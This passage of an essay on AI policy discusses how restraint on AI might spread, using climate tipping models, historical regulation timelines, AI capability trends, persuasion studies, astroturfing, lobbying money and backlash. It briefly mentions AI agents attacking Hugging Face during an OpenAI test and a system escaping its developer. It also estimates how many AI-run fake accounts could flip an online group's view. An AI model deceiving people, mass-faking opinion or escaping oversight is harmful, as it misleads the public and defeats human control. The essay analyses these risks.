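Climate researchers have studied a race of this kind with a model of people and the planet. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points*, let x be the share of people who cut their emissions, which changes at the rate

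κx(1 − x)[f(T) − β + δ(2x − 1)]

Here f(T) is the perceived cost of warming at temperature T, β is the net cost of cutting emissions, and δ is the pressure to do what most others do. The social learning rate, κ, is how quickly people notice that others are better off and copy them. If the expression in square brackets stayed at 1, x would take 59 years to rise from 5 to 50 percent with κ at 0.05, but 15 years with κ at 0.2.

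As simulated warming approaches a critical temperature, forests and oceans begin to release extra carbon, up to 5 billion tonnes a year in the worst case. If people learned fast enough, emissions fell before the planet got that hot, but otherwise the extra carbon drove the temperature up further. In the worst runs, this further warming happened around 2060 with a critical temperature of 2 °C and around 2120 with one of 3 °C.

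Hardly anyone was cutting emissions at the start, so strong norms kept people from starting until f(T) − β exceeded δ. In some runs, people became fearful enough only when the planet reached its own tipping point, and although they then changed their behaviour quickly, they were too late to prevent it. A society that waits for an AI disaster before it accepts limits could repeat this pattern.

Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues point out that their model assumes that people mix evenly and have only a yes-or-no choice, and that it leaves out government policies. AI also differs from the climate case they model, because each person who cuts emissions leaves the planet slightly cooler, whereas a single developer that keeps training can cross a dangerous threshold while everyone else abstains. The critical temperature stays the same while people argue about it, and scientists can measure how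 close the planet is to it. Nobody knows where the comparable point for AI lies, or even which quantity to measure.

### How long binding rules have taken

The time from a first public warning to a binding rule has varied enormously.

| Hazard | Early warning | Binding rule | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering with recombinant DNA | 1973, letter from scientists | 1976, conditions on American research grants | 3 |
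| Landmines | 1992, start of the international campaign | 1997, treaty | 5 |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 1954, fallout from an American test | 1963, treaty | 9 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 | 13 |
| Second-hand smoke | 1981, Japanese study of smokers' wives | 2004, Irish workplace ban | 23 |
| Asbestos | 1898, British factory inspector's report | 1931, British dust regulations | 33 |
| Lead in petrol | 1925, American health conference | 1973, first American limits | 48 |

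The starting dates are debatable. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to intervene in time when machines work faster than they do. AI would be the slowest case in the table if the count began with that warning. But California had a law in force less than three years after the open letter of March 2023, although that law sets no limit on training. The table also includes only hazards that eventually led to a rule, so it makes societies look quicker to act than they are.

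The usual measure of how fast AI is improving is the length of the tasks that the best models succeed at half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. METR, the research organization that makes the measurements, put it at 16 hours or more for the best model it tested in the spring of 2026. At Anthropic's rate, it would double nine times in three years, the shortest time in the table, and grow from two working days to about four working years.

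The mismatch is so large that even a much slower trend would hardly change the conclusion. If the doubling time were a year, AI would still reach tasks of more than three working weeks before the fastest rule in the table took effect. This calculation can't be a forecast, however, because METR considers its figures unreliable above 16 hours and the trend may not continue.

### Why there may be more time than that

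A model's performance in tests doesn't show how far people rely on it, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Companies have to turn a new AI method into products, and people then have to change their habits, workplaces and sometimes laws to use them. Factory owners got little out of electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them, and the gains took nearly forty years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

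Slow adoption would leave decades to set rules, and the private gain in the invented example would grow slowly enough for even a modest campaign to win. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals, and experiences like that make hospitals cautious. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that they expect slow effects even if the models improve quickly, so fast progress on tests doesn't refute their view.

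But their strongest figures are two years old, and reliance may be growing fastest at the companies that would have to hold back. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. That is the company's own count, and lines of code are a crude measure of work. Still, a developer whose engineers no longer write most of their own code would find it very hard to stop using its models while it checked whether they were safe.

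Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this view, because the agents were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests and no customer had deployed them. Slow institutions also delay restraint as well as adoption. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt a new tool, a legislature in the same society may take ten years to regulate it. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, argues that regulators built for a slower pace of change struggle to keep up with AI.

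### Persuasion by machine

AI can also change what people think about AI. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The conversations shifted people's opinions, and training the models to persuade increased the effect by up to 51 percent. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict in their guide that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. More recent evidence makes that doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI beat champion debaters at changing minds and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Donating costs money, but donors may not see it as acting against their interest,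 so the result doesn't quite refute the prediction.

Participants in experiments like these have already agreed to a conversation. A campaign would first have to get voters' attention, which is often the hard part. But opinions on AI policy may be easier to shift than opinions on political parties, because few voters have thought much about AI policy.

The same methods could also help spread restraint. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent for at least two months. If people can use a model to counter a false belief with evidence, campaigners could also use one to explain a safety audit to doubtful voters. In another study that year, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues used an AI system to write statements that members of a divided group could all accept. Participants preferred its statements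 to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. Such a tool might help a majority that dislikes the current pace of AI development agree on a specific rule. But developers decide how their models answer, so a movement that relied on these tools would depend on the companies it wants to restrain.

### False crowds

A committed minority prevails because it never changes its position, and a program can hold a position indefinitely. In the naming game, the minority had to make up about 24 percent of the group. If an online group of 1,000 real people behaved like the players in the game, about 320 automated accounts added to it would be enough to change its convention, provided they always took the same side. Such accounts used to repeat one another word for word, which made them easy to spot, but a language model can now give each one its own style and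 history.

Large-scale faking of public opinion predates language models. In 2017 the American communications regulator asked the public about its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, and a 19-year-old student submitted another 7.7 million against it.

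Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested how well legislators can recognize emails written by AI. They sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a model from 2020. The legislators answered the GPT-3 emails only about two percentage points less often than the students' emails.

Faked public support could in principle start a real cascade toward restraint, if people who had kept quiet believed it and spoke up. But faked support is a greater risk for supporters of restraint than for their opponents, because supporters need legislators to believe that the public is on their side. If the fraud is exposed, legislators have a reason to disregard genuine letters too, and nothing changes. That suits whoever benefits from the present course, even if they had nothing to do with the fraud. It is much harder to fake a resident speaking at a hearing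 on a data centre, or a letter whose organizers have checked every signature.

### Money

The AI industry has also started to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American campaign group that may raise unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national framework instead of separate state laws, and the first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

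The cryptocurrency industry had already tried this approach. In 2024 its super PAC spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, mostly on advertisements unrelated to cryptocurrency. Brown lost, though he might have lost anyway, since Trump carried Ohio by 11 points. Still, other legislators could see that they might lose their seats if they opposed the industry. The following July, Congress passed a law that the industry wanted.

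This spending raises a legislator's threshold for supporting restraint. She still risks little by ignoring voters who think AI is moving too fast, but acting on their opinion could now bring a multimillion-dollar campaign against her. The effect is strongest when only a few legislators support restraint, because no group can spend $40 million against each of 200 members of Congress.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, and Anthropic has its own interest in how the rules turn out. If a candidate who favours restraint wins with Anthropic's help, her opponents can say that an AI company paid for a law against its competitors.

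### Tipping the wrong way

A movement against AI can also strengthen the course it opposes. English textile workers began breaking machines in 1811. Parliament made it a capital offence the next year, and the machines stayed in use. Farm labourers in southern England had more success when they destroyed threshing machines in 1830. The courts hanged 19 of the rioters and sent almost 500 to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines never returned on the old scale. Threshing by hand was winter work, and many farmers had little to lose by going back to it. Giving up AI would be much harder for a government that sees it as the source of its military strength. If a small group attacked a data centre, the government could use that as a reason to treat peaceful opponents as a threat.

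A false alarm could do similar damage without any violence. If people hear that disaster is a year away and none comes, many will stop listening. The same may happen if the warning was right and precautions prevented the disaster, because people would see only that nothing happened.

Another danger is adopting a rule too early and keeping it too long. In 2001, after years of public alarm, the European Union adopted strict rules for genetically modified organisms. In 2018 its highest court decided that they also covered gene editing, a more precise technique that hardly existed when the rules were written. Negotiators did not agree to relax them until December 2025. By then the chemical company BASF had moved its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to North Carolina. The rules kept most modified crops out of European fields, but other countries grew them, and European farmers went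 on feeding their animals imported modified soya.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions on releasing AI models would erode unless governments kept adding to them, because they believe rival states can match the best models within months. A government that began by licensing models might end up deciding which research people may publish. They prefer defences that work wherever an attack comes from, such as better security for hospitals and stricter checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

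Strict rules don't always last, however. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions. Online shops and banks needed encryption, so the restrictions had rich opponents. Limits on AI would have even richer opponents, so a good rule is more likely to disappear too soon than a bad one is to last forever. The defences Kapoor and Narayanan recommend are still worth having, but they protect against people who misuse AI and would do much less against a system that escapes its developer.

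Legislators can give a rule an expiry date in case it turns out to be bad, but if the rule is good, its opponents then know exactly how long they have to wait for it to end. The American ban on assault weapons expired in September 2004, ten years after it began, because Congress did not renew it.
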